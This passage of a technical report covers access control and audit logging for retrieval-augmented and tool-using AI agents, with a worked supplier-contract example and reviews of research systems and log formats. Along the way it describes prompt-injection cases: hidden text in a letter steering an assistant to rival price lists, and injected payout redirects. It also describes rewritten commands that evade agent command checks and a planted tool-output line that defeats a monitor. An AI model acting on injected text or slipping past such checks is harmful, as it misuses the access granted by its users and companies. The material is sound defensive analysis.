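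VEDA can prepare for roles because a company has a limited number of them and they change slowly, but an agent with delegated access may have a new task grant for every question. In the contract example, an index of only the employee's 3,000 documents would still hold 2,600 that the assistant may not read for this task. This index would lower the inflation factor from 25 to 8, but the software would still have to filter the results by the limits on the assistant and the task.

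### Leaving the filter to the database

Budigi and Sirigiri (2026) argue in *Beyond Similarity Search* for keeping documents, vectors and permissions in one PostgreSQL database. They compared two setups on 50,000 documents belonging to 20 *tenants* (separate customers or teams that share a system). One searched the vectors, looked up the permissions in a different table and combined the results in application code. The other did all of this in one database query.

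In 1,000 queries, the split setup leaked another tenant's documents in two (0.2%), and the single-query setup leaked none. Both leaks came from simulated bugs in the application's filter, so the 0.2% depends on the choice of bugs and does not estimate how often real systems leak. Two leaks against none are also too few to establish a difference in rates. The argument for enforcing permissions in the database is that it leaves application programmers fewer chances to make a mistake.

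The published query does not fully achieve this. It checks the tenant and the permitted users in its WHERE clause, the part that states which rows to return, and a programmer who writes another query can forget that clause. Budigi and Sirigiri describe their filtering as enforced by the database engine, but the query they print relies on the programmer to include the condition. They also recommend row-level security, which would make the database add the condition itself.

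The single query was also faster than the split system when the search had filters. Its median time was 0.75 milliseconds with a date filter, compared with 9.63 for the split system, and 0.46 with tenant and category filters, compared with 1.77. Without filters, the two setups took practically the same time. The experiment simulated the split system with separate PostgreSQL tables instead of using a commercial vector database, so the absolute times are weak evidence of how such products perform. The paper also doesn't report recall. A security rule limits which rows the database returns, but the database may still search a shared vector graph and discard forbidden rows as it goes, which brings back the 4% problem.

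### How correct filters still fail

According to Liu and colleagues, claims of zero leakage almost always depend on fragile assumptions, such as perfectly clean permission data. Company filters work with copied permission lists, incomplete labels and text that other software derived from the original documents.

**Stale access lists.** Suppose the owner of a price list removes the purchasing department's access at 9 a.m., but the connector copies access lists only at night. At 3 p.m. the assistant retrieves the price list for the purchasing employee. This could be the one unpermitted read in the contract example. The decision record shows that the policy layer allowed the request, because the index still had the old access list. An auditor who compares the log with that old list will find nothing wrong. To detect the violation, the auditor needs the source's access list as of 3 p.m., so the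 source must keep a history of changes.

With nightly copying, a withdrawn permission can remain usable for up to 24 hours, and for 12 hours on average if withdrawals happen at random times. Budigi and Sirigiri measured a gap of 3.54 milliseconds between the two updates in their split setup, and none in the unified one. But their database held the original documents. If the originals are in SharePoint, a unified database still holds a copy, which can be out of date.

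A second check just before the text goes to the model reduces the risk. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of repeated verification as part of a move towards finer control. The software would check the permissions at the source for the 10 results it is about to use, which is manageable even when checking all 10,000 documents is not. It would catch permissions that somebody has withdrawn, but it couldn't recover a document that somebody shared this morning, possibly the amendment, because the old list excluded it from the results.

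**Missing labels.** When software splits a file or converts its format, a chunk can lose the label that lists who may read the document. A system that *fails open* treats a chunk without a label as available to everyone. Liu and colleagues tested this on 192 documents from Wikipedia and scientific papers. The filter blocked unauthorized documents when all labels were present, but when 12.5% of labels were missing and the system failed open, the models again copied protected text word for word, at rates of 9.4% to 12.5%.

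A system that *fails closed* withholds unlabelled chunks, in line with Saltzer and Schroeder's rule that the default should be no access. The assistant may then miss information it needs. If each document had an independent 12.5% chance of losing its label, an assistant that needs two documents would be missing at least one with probability 1 − 0.875² ≈ 23%. An administrator who sees such failures may be tempted to make the system fail open.

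Failing closed doesn't help when a label is present but incorrect, because the filter treats it as valid. The survey cites Thornton's work on systems that combine vector search with a graph of linked facts. These systems' defences remained vulnerable when 5% to 10% of document labels were randomly corrupted.

**Links to restricted documents.** In such a system, the vector search finds a starting passage and the software then follows links to related ones. A contract may name a supplier, and the supplier's entry may link to a confidential board paper about replacing it. If the software checks permission only for the contract, the model also receives the board paper, whether or not the user may read it. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes Thornton's remedy, which is to check authorization at every step along the graph. If software writes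 a summary of the supplier from both the contract and the board paper, only people who may read both should see it.

**Cached answers.** To save time, an assistant may store an answer and reuse it when somebody asks a similar question. If the software looks up stored answers by the wording of the question alone, the purchasing employee can receive an answer written for the finance director from documents only he may read. No search takes place, so the index filter doesn't run and the log entry for the new request lists no documents. A safer cache stores the identifiers of the source documents with each answer and checks the new user's permission for all of them before reusing it. It also records which earlier answer it reused, so an auditor can find which documents the assistant originally read.

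**Leftover vectors.** Deleting a document from an index often only marks its vectors as deleted. *Ghost Vectors*, a study described by Liu and colleagues, found that these vectors stay in an HNSW index until somebody rebuilds it, and that an attacker with access to the index can partly reconstruct the text. The attack barely worked on clinical notes, where the reconstruction software performed poorly on medical language. A permission filter doesn't prevent this attack, because the attacker reads the index files directly instead of sending a query.

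### Fixed rules and language models as filters

Some designs have a language model judge whether a person in a given role should see a piece of content, whereas the filters described so far apply a fixed rule to a label. *ARBITER* (Lorenzo, Drago and colleagues, 2025) describes a design that gives the model a written description of the user's role and has it classify both the question and the system's output. The design also adds the role description to the question before the vector search, which makes suitable documents more likely to rank highly but does not exclude the others. An administrator can change a role by editing its description, without retraining a model.

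Liu and colleagues report that ARBITER was right on 85% of 389 queries, which means about 58 errors. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its detections that were correct with the share of cases it detected, was 0.89, while a simple static filter scored 0.93 to 0.94. The survey also cites a model-based filter for confidential company questions whose detection rate dropped to 74.35% when the questions did not name the project. An employee who asks about "the supplier we are about to drop" could therefore get past a filter that would stop the same question if it named the supplier.

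An auditor can reproduce a fixed rule's decision by running the rule again with the user's groups, the document's access list and the policy version. To review a model's decision, the auditor needs the model version, the role description and the exact text the model judged, and a second run may still give a different result.

A model can still help where labels are too coarse, for instance when a file that the whole department may read contains one paragraph about a dismissal. It is safest to run the model after the fixed rule and allow it only to remove results. It may then wrongly remove a document the assistant needs, but it can't restore one that the rule has excluded.

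## Checking tool calls, files and web requests

A search index can filter documents because every query goes through it. An agent that can also open files, run shell commands or use a browser can reach the same documents without sending a query. Suppose the contract assistant makes this call:

read_file(path = "/contracts/supplier-17/contract.pdf")

Software can check a tool call at several points between the model and the disk, and Zhou and Zhang describe systems for each point.

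| Enforcement point | What it can tell apart | What it cannot tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| List of visible tools | An assistant that may open files from one that may not | The contract from a payroll file |
| Arguments of the call | This path from other paths | A tool that opens only this file from one that also opens others |
| Resource behind the call | This contract from other documents, whichever tool requests it | An accurate description of what a tool reads from a wrong one |
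| HTTP request | A request for this contract's web address from other requests | Several documents that arrive in one response |
| Process and file system | The files that the tool's process really opens | A read for this question from a read for another |

Checks on tool calls are the easiest to set up, but they rely on the tool doing what its call describes. The operating system can detect which file a process opens, but it has no information about the employee's question.

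### Instructions and enforced rules

A company can also write its limits into the model's instructions. Coding agents, which write and run software, read such instructions from a text file in the project folder, such as CLAUDE.md for Anthropic's Claude Code. Claude Code also has built-in controls, such as a "deny" rule that blocks a particular command before it runs. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (Yan, 2026) measured how many written security rules have a matching control.

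Yan collected 481 public CLAUDE.md files and extracted 4,661 lines and sentences with words such as "must" or "never". A language model classified 870 of them as security rules and found a matching control for 144, or 16.6%. Two security practitioners then independently labelled a sample of 180 and settled their disagreements. They accepted a match only if the control covered the whole rule, including the conditions that make an action wrong. By that standard, an estimated 4.4% of the rules had a matching control, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.6% to 6.7%. For example, a deny rule can block "rails credentials", a command that gives access to a web application's stored secrets. No built-in control can enforce "never commit secrets or tokens", because none inspects the content the agent saves.

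Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, cite this result as 84–96% of security rules having no matching control. The range reflects how strictly Yan matched rules to controls, not differences between files. It applies to one product and only to the rules that the extraction found, which were about two-thirds of those in a sample of complete files. In a second collection of files, the model found matches for 25.1% of the rules. A team may still enforce an unmatched rule with its own scripts, which Yan did not examine.

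Written instructions do influence agents. In a test Yan cites, deleting one sentence about the agent's scope raised the rate of out-of-scope actions from 0.0% to 17.1%. But a developer who writes "never" isn't told whether any control enforces the rule, and can't reliably infer it from the wording. The model found controls for 23% of rules with "never" and 11% of rules with "only".

### Rules on tools and their arguments

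The simplest enforced rule is the list of tools the assistant can use. It can't make the example call without a file tool, but if it has one, it can request the payroll file as easily as the contract unless something checks the path.

*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examines the source code of three frameworks for building agents: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit for payments. All three let developers choose which tools the model can use, but by default none of them checks the argument values against a policy before running a call. They may check that a file path is text, but the path of a payroll file would pass that check. Developers can add their own check or an approval step, and a remote service may run further checks that the public code doesn't show.

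To demonstrate the gap, Mellafe Zuvic gave LangChain a fixed call that redirected a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account, and LangChain ran it against a simulated payment system. In a companion test, real models attempted such calls when malicious text presented the unauthorized action as part of the user's task. The 12 cheaper models did so in 60% of trials on average, and the 15 flagship models in 19%.

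Mellafe Zuvic's own control, ScopeGate, refused the payout call because the account was not on an approved list. It also allowed none of 48 prepared attempts to get around it. Argument checks can still fail on unusual values. An earlier version of ScopeGate accepted a payment whose amount was "not a number", a special value for which the test "greater than the limit" returns false.

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, offer a more general rule language. Each rule in a Progent policy names a tool, allows or forbids its use, and can set conditions on the arguments, such as an exact value or a text pattern. Progent refuses any call that no rule matches. For the contract question, a rule could be:

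allow read_file when path = "/contracts/supplier-17/contract.pdf"

Writing such rules by hand for every question would take too long, so a language model drafts the first policy from the user's request. After each tool result, the model may propose a new policy. A solver, which is a program that settles logical questions exactly, then compares the two. Let C(P) be the set of calls that policy P allows. If

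C(P_new) ⊆ C(P_old),

the update only removes permissions, and Progent applies it automatically. An update that adds permissions needs approval. For this to be safe, an update that removes one permission and adds another must also count as an expansion. Shi and colleagues call the resulting guarantee *monotonic confinement*: without approval, the set of allowed calls can only shrink.

Suppose the first policy covers only the contract. The assistant reads it, finds a reference to the amendment and proposes a rule for the amendment's path, which is an expansion of the policy. If the company has set Progent to deny every expansion, the assistant may answer with the old notice period. If Progent approves every expansion, hidden text in a supplier's letter can lead the assistant to propose a rule for rival price lists, and Progent will approve that too. A person who reads both requests could tell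 them apart.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two collections of simulated attacks. On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On Agent Security Bench, Progent reduced the share of successful attacks from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents remained about as useful in both tests.

Mellafe Zuvic rejects any design in which a model writes or expands its own permissions, because text that tricks the model into a bad call could also trick it into permitting that call. Progent partly addresses this objection by deriving its first policy from the user's request, before the agent has read any outside text, and requiring approval for later expansions. But the solver can't detect whether the first policy was too broad, because it only compares each policy with the next.

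### Permissions on the resource behind the call

A rule about read_file does not cover another tool that prints lines from the same contract. Sharma and Grossman (2026), in *AC4A*, therefore attach permissions to resources and apply them to every tool that reaches the resource. The example call would go through four steps:

1. The application that holds the files describes them as a tree of directories and files. A permission for a directory covers everything below it.
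2. The user grants permissions, each of which combines a resource with an action. One could be Directory(contracts)::Directory(supplier-17) with the action "read". A question mark stands for any value, so Directory(contracts)::Directory(?)::File(contract.pdf) covers the file of that name for every supplier.
3. AC4A intercepts the call and passes the tool's name and arguments to a *permission function*, which the application's developer has written. The function returns the permissions that the call needs, in this case "read" for Directory(contracts)::Directory(supplier-17)::File(contract.pdf).
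4. AC4A subtracts the granted permissions from the needed ones and allows the call if nothing remains.

The subtraction also handles calls that need several permissions. For one action, let R₀ be the set of needed resources and h₁, …, h_k the resources that the user has granted. AC4A computes

R_j = ⋃ difference(n, h_j), over all n in R_(j−1),

for each grant in turn. It allows the call only if R_k is empty, and it repeats the calculation for every action that the call needs. Suppose one call requests the contract and the amendment, and the amendment is in a different folder. The grant for the supplier's contract folder removes the contract from the set, but the amendment remains. AC4A refuses the whole call and shows the user the remainder, so she can see which permission is missing.

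The application also supplies the difference function. The function may be cautious and leave too much in the set, but the check will then refuse some calls that the user has permitted. Sharma and Grossman write that the check stays safe as long as the function never returns anything outside the original need. The function must also keep everything that the grant does not cover, because a function that always returned an empty set would meet their condition and still allow every call.

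For agents that use a browser, a configuration file links parts of a web page to resources and actions using *selectors*, patterns that pick out elements such as a table or a button. For a calendar page, the file can specify which button's label shows the month and require permission for that month. Before the agent sees the page, AC4A puts a dark box over any element the agent lacks permission for.

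Elements that no selector matches stay visible. Sharma and Grossman chose this default because most parts of a page, such as logos and headings, need no protection. But if a redesign stops the selector for the contract list from matching, the agent sees the whole list. The same fail-open behaviour made missing labels dangerous in the search index. The web server also sends the full page to the browser before the boxes cover anything, so its log would show a read of contracts that the agent never saw.

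The evaluation consists of two demonstrations. In the first, AC4A protected the history of tic-tac-toe games. In the second, an agent booked a flight using Outlook Calendar, the travel site Expedia and a payment wallet. With permission to read the calendar for June 2026, the agent could see June but could not see July or add an event. Sharma and Grossman triggered the forbidden requests on purpose and do not report how often AC4A wrongly allowed or refused calls.

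They consider the mappings the most serious practical limitation. AC4A cannot verify that a permission function describes a tool correctly. If the function lists one contract for a tool that reads the whole folder, AC4A enforces the wrong requirement. Somebody also has to write and maintain these functions, and *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* cites a count of 177,436 agent tools in public Model Context Protocol repositories.

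### Web requests and confined processes

A browser fetches content by sending HTTP requests to a server. Zhou and Zhang describe ceLLMate, which intercepts these requests. A check at this point can stop a page before its content arrives, so the agent never receives what AC4A would have to hide. The check works less well when a site returns many suppliers' records in one response, because it can only allow or refuse the whole request.

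The checks on a call's arguments would not detect a tool that does something other than what the call describes. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a malicious Google Maps server for the Model Context Protocol. The agent's call looks harmless because it only requests details of a place. The server's code appears to contact Google, but it assembles a different internet address from a list of character codes. Many servers for this protocol run on the user's computer with all of the user's privileges, so a malicious one could also read the user's files.

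AgentBound restricts what the server's process can access. Its approach is based on Android's, where an app declares the permissions it needs. A manifest file lists the resources the server requires, such as files, network addresses or secrets, and a sandbox blocks access to everything else without changes to the server's code. If the Maps server's manifest listed only Google's address, the connection to the other address would fail.

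Bühler and colleagues collected the 296 most popular servers and automatically generated manifests from their source code. They sent 96 manifests to the servers' developers, and those who replied judged 80.9% of their manifests correct as written. In tests with malicious servers, AgentBound blocked most of the attacks.

Confining a server to the permissions in its manifest can't prevent misuse of those permissions. If the manifest lets a file server read "/contracts", the server can open any supplier's contract, no matter which employee is asking or what the question is. A company could start a separate confined process for each task, with access to only that task's files, but it would then need a new manifest for each task.

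Even a correct path can lead to the wrong file, because somebody may replace the file with a link to a different document between the check and the read. Zhou and Zhang describe ZTAC, which determines which object a name refers to, decides whether to allow access to that object, and checks at the time of use that the operation reaches it. None of these checks limits what the agent does with the text afterwards. Limiting that requires labels that follow the data.

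### What the settings permit in practice

Products combine such controls into modes with names like "ask for approval" or "plan". *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) examined what these modes permit in the coding agents OpenAI Codex, Google Gemini CLI and OpenCode. It defined 599 outcomes, such as reading a file of credentials or deleting a file outside the project folder. For each of 13 configurations, it determined which outcomes were possible and which participants (the assistant, the user, or a second model that reviews requests) had to act together to achieve them.

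Let X be the set of 599 outcomes, X_C the outcomes possible under configuration C, and m(x) the size of the smallest group that can bring about outcome x. The two main measures are:

system authority = |X_C| / |X|

authority separation = the average of m(x) over X_C

If authority separation is 1, one participant can bring about every possible outcome alone. The table leaves out Gemini's Plan mode and its optional review by a second model.

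| Configuration | Possible outcomes | Outcomes that need a second participant | Authority separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, with approval by the user or a model | 597 | 279 | 1.467 |
| Codex, Full Access | 599 | 0 | 1.000 |
| OpenCode, Build and Plan | 537 | 0 | 1.000 |
| Gemini, Default | 552 | 473 | 1.857 |
| Gemini, Auto-edit | 552 | 382 | 1.692 |
| Gemini, Yolo | 552 | 7 | 1.013 |

In Codex, Full Access adds only two outcomes, but the assistant no longer needs anyone's approval for the other 279. OpenCode's Plan mode blocks the built-in file-editing tool but leaves the shell available, so it permits the same outcomes as Build. Gemini's Plan mode removes the shell, and the number of possible outcomes drops from 552 to 76. Removing read_file from the contract assistant's list of tools therefore achieves little if the shell can still open the file.

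OpenCode also has a helper agent called Explore for looking through code. Explore can bring about all 537 outcomes on its own, so delegating work to it doesn't reduce authority.

Chen and colleagues distinguish checks on requests from boundaries around resources. They found that the command checks in Codex and OpenCode missed some dangerous commands when they were written in a different form. In Codex, a sandbox still protected files outside the project folder, so the assistant needed approval to delete them. OpenCode had no sandbox around the shell, so the assistant could delete such files without approval. They reported these findings to OpenAI and OpenCode in September 2026 and don't claim that either has confirmed them.

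The figures show what is possible, not how often it happens. They weight every outcome equally, count changes and reads together, and treat a reviewer as a participant even if he reviews carelessly. If the researchers missed a route to some outcome, the configuration permits more than the table shows.

### Delays, refusals and approval requests

Checks that follow fixed rules take very little time. AgentBound added 0.6 milliseconds on average, and Shah and Kathrotia cite a median of 8.3 milliseconds for a system that scans each tool call before it runs. A user would hardly notice either delay. Checks that consult a language model take longer. These include Progent's policy updates, which require a model to read the tool results.

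There is less evidence on how often these systems refuse calls that a task needs. ScopeGate refused none of 10 harmless calls, but a system that wrongly refuses a quarter of such calls would get the same result about 6% of the time. The effect of a refusal also depends on what the agent does next. AC4A offers four settings: the agent can ask the user for permission, look for a way around the restricted resource, have a model draft the missing permission for the user to approve, or have a model grant it without asking the user. Sharma and Grossman call the last setting "YOLO" and say it provides no security beyond a log of the permissions the agent gained.

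In Progent's AgentDojo tests, 6% of policy updates needed approval. If each task had five updates, and each update had an independent 6% chance of needing approval, about 27% of tasks would interrupt the user at least once. Tasks that lead from one document to another, like the contract question, would probably do so more often. Chen and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that people accept most permission prompts, so an approval step may provide less protection than the count of participants suggests.

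An approval in AC4A can also last longer than the need for it, because permissions remain until somebody removes them. If the employee grants access to the whole amendments folder so that the assistant can read one amendment, the assistant can still read the folder when she asks her next question. Sharma and Grossman suggest permissions that expire after a single use, but AC4A doesn't have them yet.

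## What an access record contains

To answer the question about the supplier's notice period, the assistant requests nine documents and receives eight. An auditor who later examines the answer needs to know why the policy layer allowed or refused each request and what text each allowed request returned. No single component has all this information. The policy layer can record the rule it applied, but the document doesn't pass through it. The document store can record the exact version it sent, but it may have no information about the employee's task. A log therefore needs both a decision record and an access record.

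*Signed Authorization-Evidence Records for WIMSE-Authorized AI Agent Actions* (2026), a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, proposes a similar pair of entries. The first, called a Permit, contains a *hash* of the authorized request. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes. The second, called a Closure Record, contains a hash of the request the software then sent. If the hashes differ, something changed the request in between, for example by replacing the contract's path with that of a payroll file. Both hashes describe the request, so a company that wants to prove what text came back also needs an access record.

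### Joining the entries to one answer

When a question arrives, the assistant's software creates an identifier for the answer and sends it with every tool call. Each call also has its own identifier, because the assistant may open the same document twice. The policy layer and the document store copy both identifiers into their log entries, so the auditor can find all the entries for one answer with a single search.

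*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) illustrates the value of links between records with an invented case in which a person must approve each email an agent sends. For one email, the authorization server recorded the approval at 10:02:11, the agent logged the email at 10:02:14, and the mail gateway recorded the delivery at 10:02:15. The recipient and the attachment's hash match in all three records. For another email, the agent's entry has no shared identifier and names no approval, and the company has lost the authorization server's log for that hour. Zhao's verdict is "undecidable", because the surviving records can't show whether anyone approved the email.

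If the document store doesn't record the identifier, the auditor has to match entries by user, document and time. The match can be wrong if the employee opens the contract herself while the assistant is working under her account.

The record should link each tool result to the call that produced it, and this link should come from the software that runs the tools, not from text in the results. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study that replayed recorded agent runs through a monitor. One planted line in a tool's output defeated a simple check of sources in most of the runs that the check would otherwise have flagged. Tying each result to its call prevented this.

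### The fields

The record should name the agent and its version, the employee it is acting for, and the task grant. It should identify the access token without including it, since anyone who found a valid token in the log might be able to use it. The task needs its own field because a reader can't tell from the names of the employee and the agent why the agent opened, for example, a price list.

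**Item and version.** The record needs a version number or hash to identify the text that the assistant received, because somebody may later edit the file without renaming it. If the assistant reads from a search index, the hash should be computed from the index's copy, which may be older than the original. A hash lets an auditor check whether a given file is the one the assistant read, but it can't restore the text, so the company also has to keep old versions. Shah and Kathrotia suggest keyed hashes for sensitive identifiers. With an ordinary hash, somebody could guess a short value, hash the guess and see whether it matches.

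**Query and arguments.** The record includes the search phrase that the model wrote, which differs from the employee's question and explains why the index returned an expired draft. For a file-opening tool, the record includes the path, which explains the result in the same way.

An access record should contain the decision, the reason for it and the version of the policy that was applied. A decision such as "allowed" means little unless the auditor can find the rules that applied at the time. The reason should name the rule and the fact that satisfied it, such as the employee's membership of the purchasing group.

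**Time.** The policy layer should record when it made the decision, and the document store should record when the read happened, because someone may withdraw permission in between. Agent logs often contain neither time. In the replay study, the recorded runs had no timestamps and rarely included approvals. General rules about what agents must do caught most attack chains, but because of these gaps they also flagged 29.3% of harmless runs.

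An access record includes **whether the content entered the prompt**. If a search returns ten chunks and the assistant's software puts five in the context window, all ten belong to the read set, but only those five could have influenced the answer directly. This step happens outside the document store, so the software that assembles the prompt has to record it. The model shouldn't write this entry, because its output may misstate what the prompt contained.

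The log should also include refusals. One refusal may mean that the permitted set is too small and that the assistant answered without a document it needed. A run of refusals for rival suppliers' price lists may mean that the assistant is following instructions hidden in a letter. A log of only successful reads would show neither problem. An index that filters documents before the search produces no refusals, so the log should contain the filter condition instead.

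### Recording the permitted set

The fields above describe nine requests. An auditor also needs the permitted set to judge how much more the assistant could have read. The set has 400 documents in the example but may have millions in a large company. The company can list the documents, save copies of its permission data, or save enough information to recompute the set later.

Suppose a larger company has 10 million documents, its assistant answers 10,000 questions a day, and the average permitted set is 2 million documents. Suppose also that a document identifier takes 16 bytes and an access list 200 bytes.

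| Method | Contract example | Larger company | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| List every permitted item | 6.4 KB per question | 320 GB per day | The list shows the result but not the reason, and repeats any error in the permission data |
| Mark each item in the index with a 1 or 0 | 1.25 KB per question | 12.5 GB per day | Nobody can read the marks without the matching version of the index |
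| Save all access lists every night | 2 MB per night | 2 GB per night | Changes during the day are missing |
| Save the inputs and recompute | About 0.5 KB per question | 5 MB per day, plus a history of changes | One missing input can make the set impossible to recover |

Listing also requires more permission checks. Software that filters results after a search checks only a few hundred candidates, but to produce a full list it would have to check every document for every question.

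The size of a nightly copy doesn't depend on how many questions employees ask, so it takes relatively little storage when they ask many. But it can be wrong about a particular moment. In the example of the price list with the stale access list, the copy from the night before would show the assistant's 3 p.m. read as permitted. Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026) write in another IETF draft that auditing must capture authorization as a "time-evolving state", which a nightly copy does only roughly.

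Recomputing avoids most of the storage. Let v be the index version, D_v the documents in it and L_v(d) its access list for document d. Let p be the policy version, a the attributes of the employee and the assistant, such as their groups, and g the task grant. The permitted set, as the policy layer would have applied it, is

P = {d ∈ D_v : allow(p, a, g, L_v(d)) = yes}.

For each question, the record needs only the values or identifiers of v, p, a and g. The company stores the index's access lists once, then stores each change to them. At 50,000 changes a day and 200 bytes per change, the history grows by 10 MB a day.

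In the example, this calculation gives the 400 documents that the assistant was permitted to read plus the price list, which is why the policy layer allowed the read. Using the source's access lists as they stood at 3 p.m. gives only the 400, so the policy layer shouldn't have allowed it.

Recomputing an access decision fails if an input is missing. A rule may depend on the time of day or on a risk score that nobody saved, or an administrator may have deleted an old policy version to free up space. An update to the policy software may also change how it interprets the same rule.

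The company can save the number of permitted documents and a hash of their sorted identifiers, about 40 bytes in all, so that the auditor can check that the recomputed set matches the original. Calculating the hash requires the full set, but the software can calculate it once for each combination of inputs and reuse the result, or calculate it only for a sample of questions.

### A record for the contract question

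The following record covers the assistant's read of the price list, with invented identifiers.

| Field | Decision record | Access record |
|---|---|---|
| Writer | Policy layer | Document store |
| Answer and call | ans-5512, call 6 | ans-5512, call 6 |
| Principal | Employee p-204 | Employee p-204 |
| Agent | contract-assistant, version 3.1 | contract-assistant, version 3.1 |
| Task | Notice period for supplier 17, grant tg-88 | Grant tg-88 |
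| Search phrase | "supplier 17 termination notice" | None |
| Tool and arguments | read_file, "/prices/supplier-17.pdf" | read_file, "/prices/supplier-17.pdf" |
| Item | doc-7719 | doc-7719, version 12, hash 9c41…e0 |
| Policy and attributes | Policy version 31; groups "purchasing" and "all staff"; assistant clearance version 9 | None |
| Permission data | Index of 5 October 2026, 01:00; access list revision 7 | None |
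| Permitted set | 401 documents, hash 77ab…13 | None |
| Decision and reason | Allowed by rule 14, because "purchasing" is on the access list | None |
| Time | 5 October 2026, 15:00:02.113 | 5 October 2026, 15:00:02.190 |
| Result | None | Success, pages 1 to 4 returned |
| Entered the prompt | None | Pages 1 and 2, added by the assistant's software |

The entry that reveals the violation is "revision 7", because the source's history shows that revision 8 had replaced it at 9 a.m.

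The same answer identifier should appear on nine decision records. One records a refusal, so it has no matching access record. The other eight should each have one, because the assistant received all eight documents. The log has only seven access records, so one is missing. A separate entry for the whole answer can hold the employee's question, the model's version and the three citations, so the software doesn't have to repeat them for every document.

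### Four existing formats

Purview, Microsoft's compliance service, automatically creates an audit record when somebody uses Copilot, if the company has auditing turned on. A record typically covers one prompt and its response. According to Microsoft, the AccessedResources field lists all the files, emails and other resources that Copilot accessed for the request. The entry for each resource can include an identifier, a name, an address, a sensitivity label and an action such as "read". Status shows whether the action succeeded, and PolicyDetails can name the policy that blocked or restricted it. Another field shows whether Copilot detected hidden instructions in the resource.

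Scalzi (2026) explains in *Security Monitoring of AI Agents in Microsoft Defender XDR* that companies can copy these records into Sentinel, Microsoft's security monitoring service. The fields Microsoft describes don't include a document's version, its hash or the search phrase. The Messages field contains the identifiers of the prompt and response, so an auditor has to find their text elsewhere.

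OpenTelemetry is an open standard for recording the operations of software. It calls the record of one operation a *span*. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* lists these attributes for retrieval:

- gen_ai.data_source.id identifies the knowledge source.
- gen_ai.retrieval.query.text contains the search phrase.
- gen_ai.retrieval.documents contains the returned documents, each of which should have at least an identifier and a relevance score.

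Other attributes identify the agent, the conversation and the tool call. The list has no attributes for the user, the policy or the decision, although a company can add its own. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* makes logging the full text sent to the model optional and warns that this text is likely to be sensitive. Without that text, the log shows which documents were retrieved but not which of them entered the prompt.

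These names may still change. Greptime (2026), a database company, reports that the conventions were still in "Development" status in May 2026, and the project has moved them to a separate repository. The project added the retrieval span in version 1.40, but software that already used version 1.36 or earlier is supposed to keep its old format unless someone selects the new one, so updating a library may not add the retrieval fields.

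The IETF's draft on agents, known as AIMS, sets a minimum for audit logs. It grew out of the proposal by Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, which an IETF working group adopted and then replaced with its own draft. Kasselman and colleagues require seven fields:

1. the agent's authenticated identifier
2. the user or system that delegated authority, if there is one
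3. the resource or tool
4. the requested action and the authorization decision
5. the time and an identifier that links related events
6. any risk assessment that influenced the decision
7. any withdrawal or correction of access, and its cause

Zhao criticizes the minimum for leaving out the arguments that determine an action's effect, such as an email's recipient. Reads are affected too, because the third field accepts either a resource or a tool. An entry recording that the assistant used "search_contracts" would meet the minimum without naming any document. The draft expects companies to use versioned policies, but its seven fields don't include the policy's version, the item's version, or whether the item's text entered the prompt. AIMS is unfinished, and a requirement in an IETF draft is not a legal duty.

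The fourth format is the *state-transfer record* that Shah and Kathrotia propose. The table compares the documented fields of all four.

| Field | Purview | OpenTelemetry | AIMS minimum | State-transfer record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User and agent | Both | Agent | Both, if a user delegated authority | Acting component and responsible principal |
| Task | The app and the file or chat in use | Workflow name | None | Task, when one agent delegates to another |
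| Item | Identifier, name and address | Identifier and score | Resource or tool | Identifier of each piece of text |
| Version or hash | None | None | None | Hash |
| Query and arguments | Identifiers of the messages | Both | Action without arguments | Tool and arguments |
| Policy version | Policy name, if it blocked or restricted access | None | None | Hashes of instruction files |
| Decision and reason | Status, and policy details for a restriction | None | Decision and risk assessment | Checks, results and approvals |
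| Time | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Entered the prompt | No separate field | Yes, if the company logs the full text | None | Yes |

None of the four specifies all the inputs needed to recompute the permitted set. A company that wants to recompute it has to add the index version, the user's groups and the version of the policy layer's rules.

### The state-transfer record and its test

Most logs record tool calls. Shah and Kathrotia instead propose making a record whenever the software around the model moves information. They distinguish eight kinds of transfer, including reading a tool's result, assembling the prompt, writing to memory and delegating to another agent. Another is *compaction*, in which the software replaces older parts of a conversation with a summary to free up space in the context window.

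Each record has six groups of fields:

1. the kind of transfer, the step, the session, the time and a hash of the previous record
2. the acting component, the responsible principal and the authority it used, including how often it has already used an approval
3. the identifiers, hashes and labels of the text that went in
4. the same details for the text that came out
5. the checks that ran, their results, and any limits set by the user that still apply
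6. for actions and rollbacks, identifiers that connect saved states to the temporary memory of the server running the model

The third and fourth groups let an auditor trace text through several steps. If the assistant summarizes a board paper, saves the summary and uses it a month later, the records connect the later prompt to the original paper. Purview's list of accessed resources and OpenTelemetry's list of retrieved documents have no field for this connection.

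For the test, Shah and Kathrotia used 240 runs, 120 of them harmless. They introduced faults into the other 120, with 20 runs for each of six types:

- hidden instructions with a false source
- user limits lost during compaction
- restrictions lost when memories are merged
- an old approval used again after a rollback
- a rollback that leaves old data on the server
- a second agent exceeding its authority or misusing untrusted data

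They then measured how many faults each kind of log revealed and how often it led to the exact step where the fault began.

| Log | Faults detected | False alarms in harmless runs | Faults traced to the right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry spans | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0.0% | 16.7% |
| State-transfer records, fixed checks | 91.7% | 0.0% | 91.7% |
| State-transfer records, all checks | 98.3% | 0.0% | 98.3% |

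The OpenTelemetry log had no lasting record of approvals, so permitted actions looked suspicious and caused false alarms. The fixed checks missed only cases in which a summary paraphrased a user's limit and lost the limit's meaning, and detecting those cases requires a language model.

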